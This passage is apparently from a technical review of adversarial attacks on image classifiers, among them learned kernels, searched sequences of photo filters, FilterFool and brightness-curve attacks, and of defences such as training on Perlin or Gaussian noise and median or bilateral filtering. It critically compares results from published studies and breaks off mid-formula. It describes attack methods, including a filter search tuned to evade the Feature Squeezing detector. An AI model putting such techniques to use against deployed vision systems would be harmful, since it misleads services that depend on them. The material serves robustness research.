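The VGG-13 kernel worked about as well on the other two networks as their own kernels did. Its 102% on ResNet-50 probably comes from a slightly stronger perturbation, 19.9 decibels against 20.3. The ResNet-50 kernel lost half its effect on other networks at the lower strength, so a small kernel can still depend heavily on the model. All three networks are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet, so this is an easy test of transfer.

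### Photographic filters

The filters in photo apps mainly change colour, brightness and contrast. Many of them compute each pixel's new value from its old value alone, whereas a convolution also uses the neighbouring pixels.

#### Twenty filters that nobody optimised

In *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied 20 common Instagram filters to every picture in ImageNet to create a dataset called ImageNet-Instagram. ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.1% of the original validation pictures and an average of 67.2% of the filtered ones across the 20 filters.

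The drop in accuracy varied widely between filters. "Toaster" lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, and "Gotham", which removes most of the colour, lowered it by 21. Even "1977", which changes the colours only slightly, lowered it by about 5. The filters that lowered accuracy most also caused the largest changes in the network's last block of convolutions.

That suggested a repair inside the network. A feature map is the grid of responses that one of the network's learned filters produces for a picture. Wu and colleagues normalise each map and then rescale it:

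new value = γ · (old value − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

If a feature map has the values 1, 3 and 5 for the original photograph, and a photo filter changes them to 2, 3 and 4, normalisation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying by γ = 1.63 and adding β = 3 then restores 1, 3 and 5. Since each photo filter needs its own correction, a small additional network predicts γ and β for every map from the picture.

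The version for ordinary networks adds the corrected map to the old one instead of replacing it. Accuracy fell to 36.2% in a simpler variant without this step. The original network's weights stay fixed, and training the small network used only one filtered copy of every tenth ImageNet picture.

| Method | Accuracy on filtered pictures |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unchanged | 67.2% |
| Predicted scaling and shifting | 71.4% |
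| Retraining on the same small set | 72.5% |
| Retraining on all filtered training pictures | 74.5% |
| A separate retrained network for each filter | 75.6% |

The correction recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Retraining recovered more but adapted less well to new classes. When Wu and colleagues trained on half of the classes and tested on the other half, the retrained network scored 60.0%, below the unchanged network's 67.6%, while the correction reached 71.4%. The correction evidently learned something about the filters, not just the objects. However, it can't restore colour that a filter has removed. Its effect on unfiltered pictures is unclear because the tables for it cover only filtered ones.

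Researchers still test models with colour changes of this kind. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on images with altered brightness, contrast, saturation or gamma, among other disturbances.

#### Searching for a harmful sequence

An attacker can also combine filters and adjust their settings. Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, used imitations of five Instagram filters: Clarendon, Juno, Reyes, Gingham and Lark. Each has an intensity α, which controls its characteristic effect, and a strength s, which mixes the result with the original:

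output = (1 − s) · original + s · filtered

If each of the five filters is used once, they can be applied in 120 orders, each with ten settings. An outer evolutionary search recombines and alters the sequences, and an inner search tunes the settings. The final sequence is the same for every picture.

The search looks for filters that change many labels and escape detection. The detector, Feature Squeezing, compares the classifier's probabilities for a picture with those for smoothed copies and copies with fewer colour levels. It flags the picture if they differ too much. Suppose candidate A changes 60% of labels with 3% detected, and B changes 65% with 5% detected. Neither is better on both counts, so the search ranks them equally. A candidate that changes 58% with 6% detected is worse than both on both counts, so it ranks below them.

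Baia and colleagues ran the search on 200 CIFAR-10 images and tested the result on the other 9,800 test images. Depending on the inner search method, the filters changed 56% to 64% of the labels, and the detector caught 3.4% to 4.5% of the successful attacks. In earlier research, the same detector had caught about 85% of examples from eleven other attacks. But the search used this detector's verdicts, so the low rate is weak evidence of how other detectors would do.

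The paper gives no success rate for the five filters at ordinary settings, so it is also hard to tell how much the search contributed. In one comparison, sequences of three filters changed 46.5% of labels and sequences of five changed 70%, but five filters probably also alter the picture more. The target was a small convolutional network, and Baia and colleagues had not yet tested larger models or whether the attack transfers to other models.

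The attack needs no weights or gradients. The default settings imply roughly 90,000 queries for the search, and the detector adds more. After the search, attacking a new picture requires no further queries.

#### Imitating a filter while changing the label

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, start from an ordinary enhancement filter and look for a picture that resembles its output but gets a different label. Their method, FilterFool, trains a small convolutional network from scratch for every photograph, with up to 3,000 rounds of training. The network's output is the change to the picture, and its loss has two parts:

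- The structure loss grows as this change departs from the one the ordinary filter would make.
- The adversarial loss adds up the classifier's positive scores for all labels in the same group as the original, then subtracts the highest score outside the group.

The second part prevents trivial successes such as changing a label from one dog breed to another. The researchers sorted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, one of which contains 130 kinds of dog. An iterative version of FGSM made the classifier mistake the dog for another breed in 336 of 390 dog pictures. FilterFool changed the label of almost every picture to one in a different group.

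The study also tested the same filters without fitting. On ResNet-50, logarithmic brightening changed 6% of labels, non-linear sharpening 29%, strong gamma correction 39% and strong linear sharpening 51%. With FilterFool, all four reached about 100%.

The attack transferred to another classifier much less than the raw rates suggest. Shamsabadi and colleagues fitted sharpened pictures to ResNet-18 or AlexNet, and these changed 33% and 32% of ResNet-50's labels, respectively. The ordinary sharpening filter changed 29%, so most of the effect probably came from the filter rather than the fitting. For the brightening filter, fitting raised the rate from 6% to about 15%.

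#### Bending the brightness curve

*ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a lightness attack that needs only 64 numbers per picture. The attack separates lightness from colour and divides the lightness scale into 64 pieces, each with its own slope. Together, the pieces form a curve that maps each old lightness to a new one. Gradient steps adjust the slopes until the classifier's label changes.

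The attack changed ResNet-50's label for 84% of pictures when its curve could only rise. Letting the curve fall in places, so that a lighter object could become darker than its surroundings, raised this to 94%. Huang and colleagues then added random starting slopes and two constraints to keep the pictures natural, and the finished attack reached 97.5%. It took about 5 hours, compared with over 100 for FilterFool. If both times cover the 3,000 test pictures, the attack took about 6 seconds per picture and FilterFool took more than two minutes.

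They also tried to recreate the altered lighting with real lamps. New photographs of 50 objects fooled the network in 80% of cases. However, they don't report a comparison with arbitrary lighting changes, which might have caused many of the same errors.

### Measuring change without a pixel budget

A pixel budget treats every change of the same size alike. Making a whole photograph 30 steps brighter breaks a budget of 16 at almost every pixel and gives a PSNR of 18.6 decibels, worse than the fitted kernels had, but most people would just see a longer exposure. A fine checkerboard of +16 and −16 stays within the budget but looks like a fault. Gamma correction at a setting that Shamsabadi and colleagues used turns a mid-grey of 128 into 64 and leaves black and white unchanged.

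Clipping a colour filter to a small limit on pixel changes would destroy the effect that makes it look natural. *IDATA* (2026), which attacks classifiers with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), similarly argues against rigid pixel limits because they keep an attack from changing a picture's content in meaningful ways.

Researchers have used several substitutes:

- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in two pictures, with 1 for identical ones. FilterFool's pictures scored 0.97 to 0.99 on average, but in comparison with the ordinary filter's output and not with the original photograph.
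- LPIPS measures how differently a neural network responds to the two pictures. On ResNet-50, the lightness attack scored 0.124 and FilterFool 0.111, where lower means more similar.
- PIQE and NIQE rate a picture without comparing it to an original, which suits an attack whose victim never sees the original.

Huang and colleagues highlight their attack's NIQE score of about 29, where lower is better. But their attack visibly relights the photograph, while PGD with a budget of only 2 scored about 47 even though its images look almost exactly like the originals. NIQE is therefore weak evidence of what people would find natural.

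Shamsabadi and colleagues showed 33 observers an original photograph with two filtered versions, one ordinary and one from FilterFool, for seven seconds. In 83% of answers, the observers saw no difference between the filtered versions. This shows that FilterFool imitates its filters well, but the observers didn't have to say whether either version looked edited. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a more general method for having people evaluate attacks that have no pixel limits. For colour attacks, its participants came from an online recruitment service that screened them for colour blindness.

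### Ordinary, searched and learned filters

| Method | Access needed | Work for each new picture | Visible change | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo filter (Wu and colleagues) | None | One filter | From slight to drastic | Accuracy down 9 points on average, 29 at worst |
| Searched sequence (Baia and colleagues) | Outputs of the model and detector | Five filters | Looks like an edited photo; no measurements | 56–64% of labels changed |
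| Learned kernel (Warnecke and Rieck) | Weights and at least 100 pictures | One convolution | Blurred spots at 20 decibels | 30–80% of labels changed |
| Network for each picture (FilterFool) | Weights | Up to 3,000 training rounds | Close to an ordinary filter | About 100% of labels changed |

The damage figures come from different networks and images and use different measures, so they don't show whether a learned kernel is better than a searched sequence. Comparisons within one study are more informative. A fitted kernel succeeded two or three times as often as a fixed edge filter at the same PSNR, and FilterFool raised the success rate of ordinary filters from 6–51% to nearly 100% with little further visible change.

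An attacker with no access to the classifier could still pick a harsh filter. The Toaster filter, which anyone can apply with a few taps, left ResNet-50 with 47% accuracy. People also post filtered pictures because they like how they look, so a service that labels photographs from social media would make these errors even if nobody attacked it.

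## Training on procedural noise and filtered images

Training a classifier on noisy or filtered images can prepare it to handle them. Wu and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on copies of images with Instagram filters applied, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to those filters. However, they knew which 20 filters to expect, and an attacker can choose any pattern. The value of training on procedural noise therefore depends on whether the network learns to resist noise in general or only the kind in its training set.

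### The procedure and its choices

The program adds a newly generated pattern to each training picture, clips the result to the valid range and trains the network on it with the original label.

The noise pattern can come from random settings or from a search, in which the program tries several patterns and trains the network on one that fools it. The search method is adversarial training limited to patterns the noise formula can produce, and it requires extra passes through the network for every image.

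Training can start from random weights or from a network already trained on ordinary pictures. The second option, fine-tuning, usually takes much less time. The developer can then update all layers or only the last one, which turns the features from earlier layers into class scores. Updating only the last layer takes little computation but leaves the early filters unchanged. If Co and colleagues are right that procedural noise causes errors through those filters, updating only the last layer can't prevent many of those errors.

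The developer must also decide how many training pictures get noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained from scratch and added noise to every picture, at strengths ranging from almost nothing to a maximum. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned an already trained network and left half of the pictures in each batch clean to keep its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Both groups used Gaussian noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel.

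### Early uses of Perlin noise in training

Researchers used Perlin noise in training before anyone proposed it as a defence against procedural attacks. RazorNet, which Taheri, Salem and Yuan published in 2019, used it to improve accuracy and robustness. Tang and colleagues name RazorNet as the closest earlier work and say its developers didn't explain why they chose Perlin noise or how it differs from other noise.

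Bae, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *A Perlin Noise-Based Augmentation Strategy for Deep Learning with Small Data Samples*, used noise to combine images rather than adding it to them. They wanted a network to recognise disease patterns in CT scans of lungs, but had only 600 labelled patches of 20×20 pixels, 100 for each of six tissue types. To create more, they generated simplex noise and took each pixel from one original patch where the noise was positive and from another where it was negative. Each pixel kept the label of the patch it came from.

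Accuracy on the test patches rose from 82.1% with ordinary augmentation (flips and weak Gaussian noise) to 89.5%. Over three quarters of this gain came from one tissue type, reticular opacity, where accuracy rose from 50.0% to 84.3%. On whole lungs, accuracy improved by four or five percentage points, depending on which radiologist's labels were the reference, but accuracy on honeycombing, a pattern of small walled cavities, fell by eight to ten points. Bae and colleagues suspect that the stencil cut up the honeycombs, which can be larger than the stencil's pieces.

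The study didn't compare the noise stencil with a simpler one, such as a straight cut, so the benefit may have come from mixing patches rather than from the shape of the noise. It is evidence that procedural noise can help when labelled pictures are scarce, but it didn't test the network's robustness to attacks.

### Fine-tuning EfficientNet-B0 on Perlin noise

Tang and colleagues ran the main test of Perlin noise training as a defence. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet pictures, adding a random Perlin pattern to each. When they trained from scratch, accuracy stayed below 60% on both clean and noisy pictures. Reducing the share of noisy pictures or using patterns from a Bayesian search didn't help.

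They then fine-tuned a network that had already learned from ordinary ImageNet pictures. These are its accuracies in per cent after one and two epochs, or passes through the training set:

| Layers updated | Clean, 1 epoch | Noisy, 1 epoch | Clean, 2 epochs | Noisy, 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.89 | 66.23 | 70.96 | 67.59 |
| Last only | 49.30 | 46.44 | 46.45 | 46.45 |
| Last only, from random weights | 54.80 | 46.16 | 53.08 | 47.83 |

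Fine-tuning all layers worked far better than fine-tuning only the last one. This is consistent with the noise disturbing the early filters, though fine-tuning all layers often works better for other reasons too.

After one epoch, the fully updated network did better on noisy pictures than on clean ones, so it had adapted to noise but lost accuracy on ordinary photographs. A second epoch recovered ten points of clean accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 normally scores about 77% on ImageNet, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by roughly six points. Clean accuracy was still rising quickly when training stopped, so a longer run might have reduced this loss.

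#### Searched patterns did worse than random ones

Tang and colleagues compared training on random patterns with training on patterns found by searching for ones that fool the network. Networks trained on the searched patterns always had lower accuracy, whether training updated all layers or only the last.

Searching for the most harmful pattern for each image took about 80 hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At that rate, the 1.28 million training images would have taken about 85 days, so Tang and colleagues stopped at the first pattern that caused an error, stored it and tried it first on later images. Most images needed only the random patterns that begin the search, so the team expected the two training sets to be nearly the same.

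The paper doesn't explain the difference. It may be that the stored patterns made the training set less varied, because a pattern that had worked once would appear repeatedly.

Rusak and colleagues had more success with a search, although they didn't use Perlin noise. They trained a second network to generate the most harmful noise it could, alternating between updates to this generator and the classifier. The classifier reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, compared with 49.4% for training on Gaussian noise. Part of the training noise came from earlier versions of the generator, to keep the classifier robust to older patterns. Without this, accuracy was only 48.9%, below the result for Gaussian noise.

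#### Accuracy under attack

In a separate test, Tang and colleagues attacked the network before and after two epochs of full fine-tuning. The remaining accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Original network | After Perlin training |
|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise | 34.92 | 59.54 |
| FGSM | 0.00 | 14.80 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training on Perlin noise raised accuracy under that noise by almost 25 percentage points but gave no protection against PGD. The small gain against FGSM is of little use because an attacker can use PGD instead.

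The network fine-tuned on noise was only 12.04% accurate even against PGD perturbations computed for the original network. Fine-tuning had changed the network too little to stop those perturbations from working.

The 59.54% in this test is about eight points below the 67.59% that the same kind of network reached on noisy pictures during fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues don't explain the gap. The attack test may have used different noise settings, patterns found by search, or another set of pictures. The lower figure is safer to quote because it can be compared with a measurement of the original network.

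They also don't give the perturbation budget for any of these tests. They didn't train a second network on Gaussian noise, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain required Perlin patterns.

#### Adding Perlin training to an adversarially trained network

Since Perlin training didn't stop gradient attacks, Tang and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of training. They took an Inception v3 that had been through ensemble adversarial training and fine-tuned it on Perlin noise:

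| Network | FGSM | PGD | Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3 | 76.6% | 73.5% | 20.6% |
| The same after Perlin training | 75.9% | 72.9% | 73.6% |

This is their best result. Accuracy under Perlin noise rose by 53 points, while accuracy under the gradient attacks fell by less than one. (They got those last fractions of a point back with a separate noise detector, a defence that acts on the input.)

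The starting figure of 20.6% matches the share of pictures that survived the Bayesian search in Tang and colleagues' first experiment (2,063 out of 10,000), so it may have been measured with noise found by search. If the 73.6% was measured with random noise, the improvement is partly due to an easier test, but they don't say which kind of noise they used.

The PGD figures are suspiciously high. Ford and colleagues note that the published ensemble-trained models are only minimally more robust to white-box PGD than ordinary ones, yet 73.5% of this network's answers were still correct under PGD. The most likely explanation is that Tang and colleagues computed the perturbations on another network, as ensemble adversarial training does, or used a very small perturbation budget. So the experiment suggests that Perlin training can be added without undoing an existing defence against transferred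 perturbations, but it doesn't show that the combined network resists an attacker who has its weights.

### Why the protection may be narrow

Training on noise lowers the average error but not the worst-case error. A short calculation shows how much the two can differ when neighbouring pixels change together.

#### Noise as a penalty on the gradient

Suppose a network has one output y and should produce the value t, and the loss is the squared error. Adding a small noise pattern ξ to the picture changes the output by approximately

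Jξ + ½·ξᵀHξ

where J is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixel values and H holds the second derivatives. If the noise has a mean of zero, averaging the squared error over many patterns gives

average error ≈ (y − t)² + JΣJᵀ + (y − t)·tr(HΣ)

The covariance matrix Σ records how strongly each pixel value varies and how much each pair varies together. If the network's outputs are, on average, neither too high nor too low for similar pictures, the last term averages to zero, leaving the ordinary error plus a penalty, JΣJᵀ. For a network with several outputs, the penalties add up to tr(JΣJᵀ).

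Christopher Bishop published the best-known case of this result in 1995. He assumed small, zero-mean noise that has the same variance for every input value and is uncorrelated between them. The penalty is then σ² times the sum of the squared gradient entries, which statisticians call Tikhonov regularisation. It discourages steep gradients equally in every direction. Image classifiers usually minimise a different loss, cross-entropy, so the formula is only a guide for them.

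#### Two pixels

Take a picture with only two pixels, each with a noise variance of σ². If the noise in the two pixels has a correlation of 0.9, as in a smooth texture, the penalty for a gradient of J = (3, −3) is

σ²·(9 + 9 − 2 × 0.9 × 9) = 1.8σ²

The table compares this with uncorrelated noise and with a gradient whose entries have the same sign:

| | J = (3, −3) | J = (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with uncorrelated noise | 18σ² | 18σ² |
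| Penalty with correlation 0.9 | 1.8σ² | 34.2σ² |
| Largest change an attacker can cause | 6ε | 6ε |

Training on smooth noise strongly penalises sensitivity to overall brightness but barely penalises sensitivity to differences between neighbouring pixels. An attacker can exploit either equally well. If the output's gradient with respect to two neighbouring pixels is J = (3, −3), raising one pixel by ε and lowering the other by ε changes the output by 6ε.

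A test with the same smooth noise wouldn't reveal the problem. For example, suppose the first gradient applies and the label changes when the output falls by 4σ. Normally distributed smooth noise then causes an error about 0.14% of the time, uncorrelated noise of the same strength causes one about 17% of the time, and an attacker with a budget of ε = σ succeeds every time.

This is only an illustration, because banded Perlin noise need not be smooth. At full slope, the sine completes a cycle every λ/φ pixels. Tang and colleagues drew their training patterns from two groups, both with a sine frequency around 40, and with a lattice spacing around 2.5 (fine) or 60 (broad). If these are Co and colleagues' φ and λ, a cycle takes a sixteenth of a pixel in the fine group and 1.5 pixels in the broad one. The fine patterns would look almost like independent noise. In the broad patterns, neighbouring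 pixels would vary together where the underlying noise is nearly flat, but often in opposite directions where it is steep. The low PGD accuracy therefore can't be due to smoothness alone.

#### The argument from the Taylor series

Tang and colleagues give a different reason why Perlin noise isn't equivalent to Gaussian noise. They expand the network's output in powers of the noise and point out that the terms from the third power onwards don't vanish for Perlin noise. But those terms don't vanish for Gaussian noise either. For both types of noise, the terms are negligible if the noise is weak and may matter if it is strong.

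The third-power term averages to zero for both Gaussian and Perlin noise, because a pattern and its negative are equally likely. For Perlin noise, this holds if each lattice arrow is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite direction, since reversing all the arrows reverses the sign of the whole pattern, even after the sine is applied.

The difference is in the second-power term, which contains products of the noise in two pixels. Bishop requires the noise to be uncorrelated between inputs, by which he means the separate values that enter the network, here the pixels. Perlin noise can be strongly correlated between pixels. Tang and colleagues write that their noise is uncorrelated "between different inputs", which is true if an input means a whole picture, because each picture gets a new pattern. They are right that the two kinds of training differ, but their argument doesn't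 show why.

#### Errors close to the original picture

Even uncorrelated noise gives limited protection, for a geometrical reason that Ford and colleagues explain. In a model with a flat boundary between two labels, the distance d from a picture to the nearest error depends on the noise strength σ and the error rate μ under that noise:

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture. Typical noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The classifier is therefore correct on 99% of the noisy pictures, but a change less than a twentieth as large as typical noise is enough to cause an error if it is in the right direction.

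Lowering the error rate helps slowly. If noise training reduced it a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the distance would grow only from 0.23 to 0.37.

Neural networks don't have flat decision boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of their results were close to the values the formula gives. Training on Gaussian noise moved the nearest errors further away, and adversarial training moved them further still.

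### What training on Gaussian noise achieves

Studies of Gaussian noise are larger and better controlled than those of Perlin noise, and they report the same kind of uneven gain. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) compares four ways of training a network on CIFAR-10. The test set was CIFAR-10-C, a version with common corruptions, and the accuracies below are in per cent:

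| Training | Average | Speckle noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 70 | 90 | 82 |
| Gaussian noise | 83 | 92 | 72 | 57 |
| Adversarial | 81 | 82 | 73 | 77 |
| AutoAugment | 86 | 81 | 95 | 95 |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on speckle noise by 22 points and lowered it on fog by 18. The researchers' explanation is that Gaussian noise contains much more fine detail than photographs do, so a network trained on it learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patches of light and dark. Fog and low contrast change those patches.

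This suggests that ordinary noise training may not stop procedural attacks, because the benchmark's fog is a procedural cloud texture. Co and colleagues also found that an adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to broad Perlin and Gabor patterns than to fine ones.

AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of edits to the training images, had the best average and no such weakness, although its designers had tuned the mix for clean accuracy rather than robustness.

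#### Training on noise that resembles fog

If broad changes are the problem, training on broad noise should fix it. To test this, the researchers trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every scale, from the broadest waves to the finest.

The network became more robust to single broad waves, as the covariance argument predicts. But its accuracy on fog fell, from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest.

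So matching the covariance of a disturbance isn't enough. The researchers suggest that photographs carry most of their information in broad features, which makes those features hard for a network to learn to ignore. Fog also brightens the whole picture and reduces its contrast, whereas the training noise brightened some areas and darkened others, a difference that the covariance doesn't capture. A network trained on Perlin noise might likewise fail on real clouds or smoke, even if they have the same scale as the noise.

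#### Compression can erase the gain

Ford and colleagues found an even narrower kind of learning. Their Inception v3, trained on Gaussian noise, had the following accuracy on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise, averaged over five strengths:

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added just before the test | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Noisy pictures saved as JPEG files | 36.6% | 40.3% |

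Saving the noisy images as JPEGs, a change people can hardly see, removed most of the benefit of training on noise. At the highest noise strength, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%. The network had apparently learned to cope with the exact statistics of the noise, which the compression altered.

This didn't happen to Rusak and colleagues, who also tested on JPEG files. Their averages imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from about 27% to 59%. They used stronger noise, a different network and fine-tuning, so it isn't clear which choice made the difference. Many websites compress uploaded pictures, so anyone who trains on Perlin noise should also test on compressed pictures. Tang and colleagues don't report doing this.

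#### Small gains against gradient attacks

Rusak and colleagues' main result is that training on noise also helps against other kinds of corruption. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. When the noise corruptions were excluded from the evaluation, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 points. The strength of the noise mattered a great deal, and strong noise, with a standard deviation of about half the pixel scale, worked best.

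They also measured accuracy under white-box attacks:

| Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.5% |

The ten-point gain was measured with a perturbation budget of only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one step out of 255. Most experiments with procedural noise allow 16 steps, over 60 times as much. Rusak and colleagues only wanted to check that noise training hadn't made the network easier to attack, and the result doesn't support a stronger claim.

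They later let their noise generator produce patterns in which pixels up to three apart vary together. Here too, structured noise helped mainly against disturbances that resembled it. Accuracy improved on snow, which looks similar to the generated noise, but average accuracy on the other non-noise corruptions was almost the same as with Gaussian noise training (47.0% against 47.1%).

### Coarse noise and other visible changes

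In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang studied 24 visible changes to a picture, including rotation, blur, clouds and several kinds of noise. Two were types of coarse noise, which alters blocks of pixels instead of single ones. For each change, the attacker tried 50 random settings on every picture and used the most harmful one.

Coarse noise reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to as little as 0.1%. The network was easy to fool because Sehwag and colleagues had trained it without any augmentation, not even the standard flips and crops. Its clean accuracy was 68.4%, well below the 76% that ResNet-50 usually reaches. Coarse noise can also hide parts of the object, so some of the altered images may have been hard for people to classify too.

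As a defence, they applied one random version of the change to each training image. In a test on ten classes, this worked about as well as searching for the worst of ten versions and took a sixth of the computation. Tang and colleagues' experience with searched patterns supports the same conclusion. When a formula has only a few parameters, random draws soon cover most of what it can produce, so searching adds little.

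The protection weakened quickly with distance from the training data. These are the average gains on ImageNet for networks that each trained on one type of noise:

| Tested on | Gain in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The same noise | 37.3 points |
| Other types of noise | 6 points |
| Blur | 3 points |
| Clouds, fog and snow | 0 points |
| Brightness and contrast | −4 points |

A developer can train a network on all 24 changes. Sehwag and colleagues applied one, chosen at random, to each training picture, which raised average accuracy under attack from 21.4% to 50.0%. Clean accuracy also rose, to 71.8%, probably because the original network had trained without augmentation.

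But on the ten-class set, a network trained on all 24 changes had 0% accuracy against small pixel-by-pixel perturbations with a budget of 2 out of 255. Tang and colleagues saw the same failure with PGD. Adding such perturbations to the training mixture raised accuracy against them to 64% and lowered accuracy on the visible changes by only one to five points. This result supports combined training more strongly than Tang and colleagues' Inception v3 result does, although distinguishing ten classes is much easier than distinguishing a thousand.

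### Retraining on filter residuals

Agarwal and colleagues tried retraining as a defence against CiPer, their attack that either adds or subtracts the difference between a picture and its filtered copy. A network trained on one version of the attack still failed on the other.

With a smoothing filter, one sign of the strength φ sharpens the picture and the other blurs it. Training on one may make the other more harmful. For small φ, the attack changes the score of the correct label by about φ·(J·N), where J is the gradient of that score and N is the residual. If sharpening raises the score, blurring lowers it by a similar amount. Training only on sharpened pictures rewards a network for relying on sharp detail, which blurring removes.

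Random noise doesn't create this incentive, because each pattern is as likely as its negative. A developer could also avoid it with CiPer by choosing the sign at random for each training picture. Training one network on several filters may reduce accuracy only slightly, since Wu and colleagues' single retrained network did almost as well on photo filters as a separate network for each filter.

### Waves and mixed augmentation since 2024

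No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a classifier on Perlin or Gabor noise and then attacked it. The closest recent method is Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation, which adds regular waves of random width and direction to each colour channel. The result looks like Gabor noise without its fading patches.

Kuiper, in *Evaluating Auxiliary Frequency-basis Augmentation under adversarial attacks*, a student paper from 2024, tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 out of 255. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard collection that runs several strong attacks in turn and counts a picture as correct only if it survives them all. For a ResNet-18, the accuracies were:

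| Test | Without waves | With waves |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 95.15% | 94.69% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 59.19% | 76.92% |
| Gradient attack (APGD) | 0.00% | 0.50% |
| All AutoAttack attacks | 0.00% | 0.27% |

Kuiper concludes that the waves consistently improve robustness, but at this budget the figures support that only for the Square Attack, which changes square blocks at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. Kuiper allowed it few queries, so an attacker with more queries might succeed more often. An attacker who has the model's weights still succeeds on more than 99% of images.

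Research on common corruptions has meanwhile moved towards mixtures of many edits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, compare several of these mixtures and add a method of their own. During training, they identify the filters in a layer whose responses change least when a picture is corrupted, and replace the others with flipped and shuffled copies of these. They measure errors on ImageNet-C relative to an older network, AlexNet, which counts as 100:

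| Network and training | Relative error | With their method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix (mixed edits) | 72.8 | 68.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 66.5 | 61.5 |

A newer architecture, ConvNeXt-base, scored 53.6 even without their method. The tests covered only common corruptions, not adversarial attacks. The figures still set a higher standard for noise training, because it may improve on a plainly trained ResNet-50 by less than a current network and training recipe would.

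## Filtering or masking the input before classification

A developer can also change each image before the network classifies it. A filter may remove some of the noise, and added noise may disrupt a perturbation that an attacker has fitted to the network. Co and colleagues favour such defences because they don't require training against every kind of attack. Ensemble adversarial training had given little protection against their procedural noise.

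### Median filtering

In this 3×3 patch, the centre pixel is a speck of noise:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 103 | 98 |
| 102 | 116 | 99 |
| 101 | 97 | 104 |

In order, the values are 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 and 116. The median is the fifth value, 101, so a median filter changes the centre from 116 to 101 and the speck disappears.

Procedural noise has larger structures. Suppose a pattern with a budget of 16 covers a uniform grey area of 100 and moves every pixel to either 84 or 116. The filter then does the following to a bright pixel:

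| Pattern around the bright pixel | Pixels at 84 | Pixels at 116 | Value after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bright dot | 8 | 1 | 84 |
| Stripes one pixel wide | 6 | 3 | 84 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 4 | 5 | 116 |
| Edge of a stripe at least two pixels wide | 3 | 6 | 116 |
| Inside a broad band | 0 | 9 | 116 |

Straight stripes at least two pixels wide pass through the median filter unchanged, and stripes one pixel wide swap light and dark. The median of nine values that are all 84 or 116 is also 84 or 116, so here the filter can rearrange the noise but can't bring any pixel closer to 100. Co and colleagues similarly suspect that the noise persisted in their results because it swings between its extremes.

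Inception v3 was retrained with a median filter in front of it and attacked with 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns at budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16. The filter lowered the mean and median universal evasion rates by 13.2–16.9% for Perlin noise and 7.2–10.8% for Gabor noise.

These figures are probably percentage points, because Co and colleagues describe the decrease as a "consistent amount" across budgets. If so, the median Perlin pattern at a budget of 16 would still cause errors on 41–45% of images, down from 57.7%. If the figures are relative, it would cause errors on 48–50%. The percentage-point reading is open to doubt because a drop of 13.2 points seems large for the smallest budget. If the retrained network still misclassified 22.3% of clean images, the evasion rate without the filter would have to be at least 35.5% at that budget, but Co and colleagues don't report that rate.

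Much of the damage remains on either reading. Perlin noise probably lost more of its effect because its random settings often produce very thin bands, which the filter can break up. The experiment doesn't separate the filter's effect from that of retraining, because it didn't include a network retrained without a filter.

### Filters against simplex and Worley noise

Yan and colleagues tested Gaussian, bilateral and median filters against noise with a budget of about 12. They concluded that, on ImageNet, the filters had no effect.

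On CIFAR-10, a bilateral filter worked well. It averages neighbouring pixels but gives little weight to those with very different values:

weight = exp(−d²/(2a²)) · exp(−v²/(2b²))

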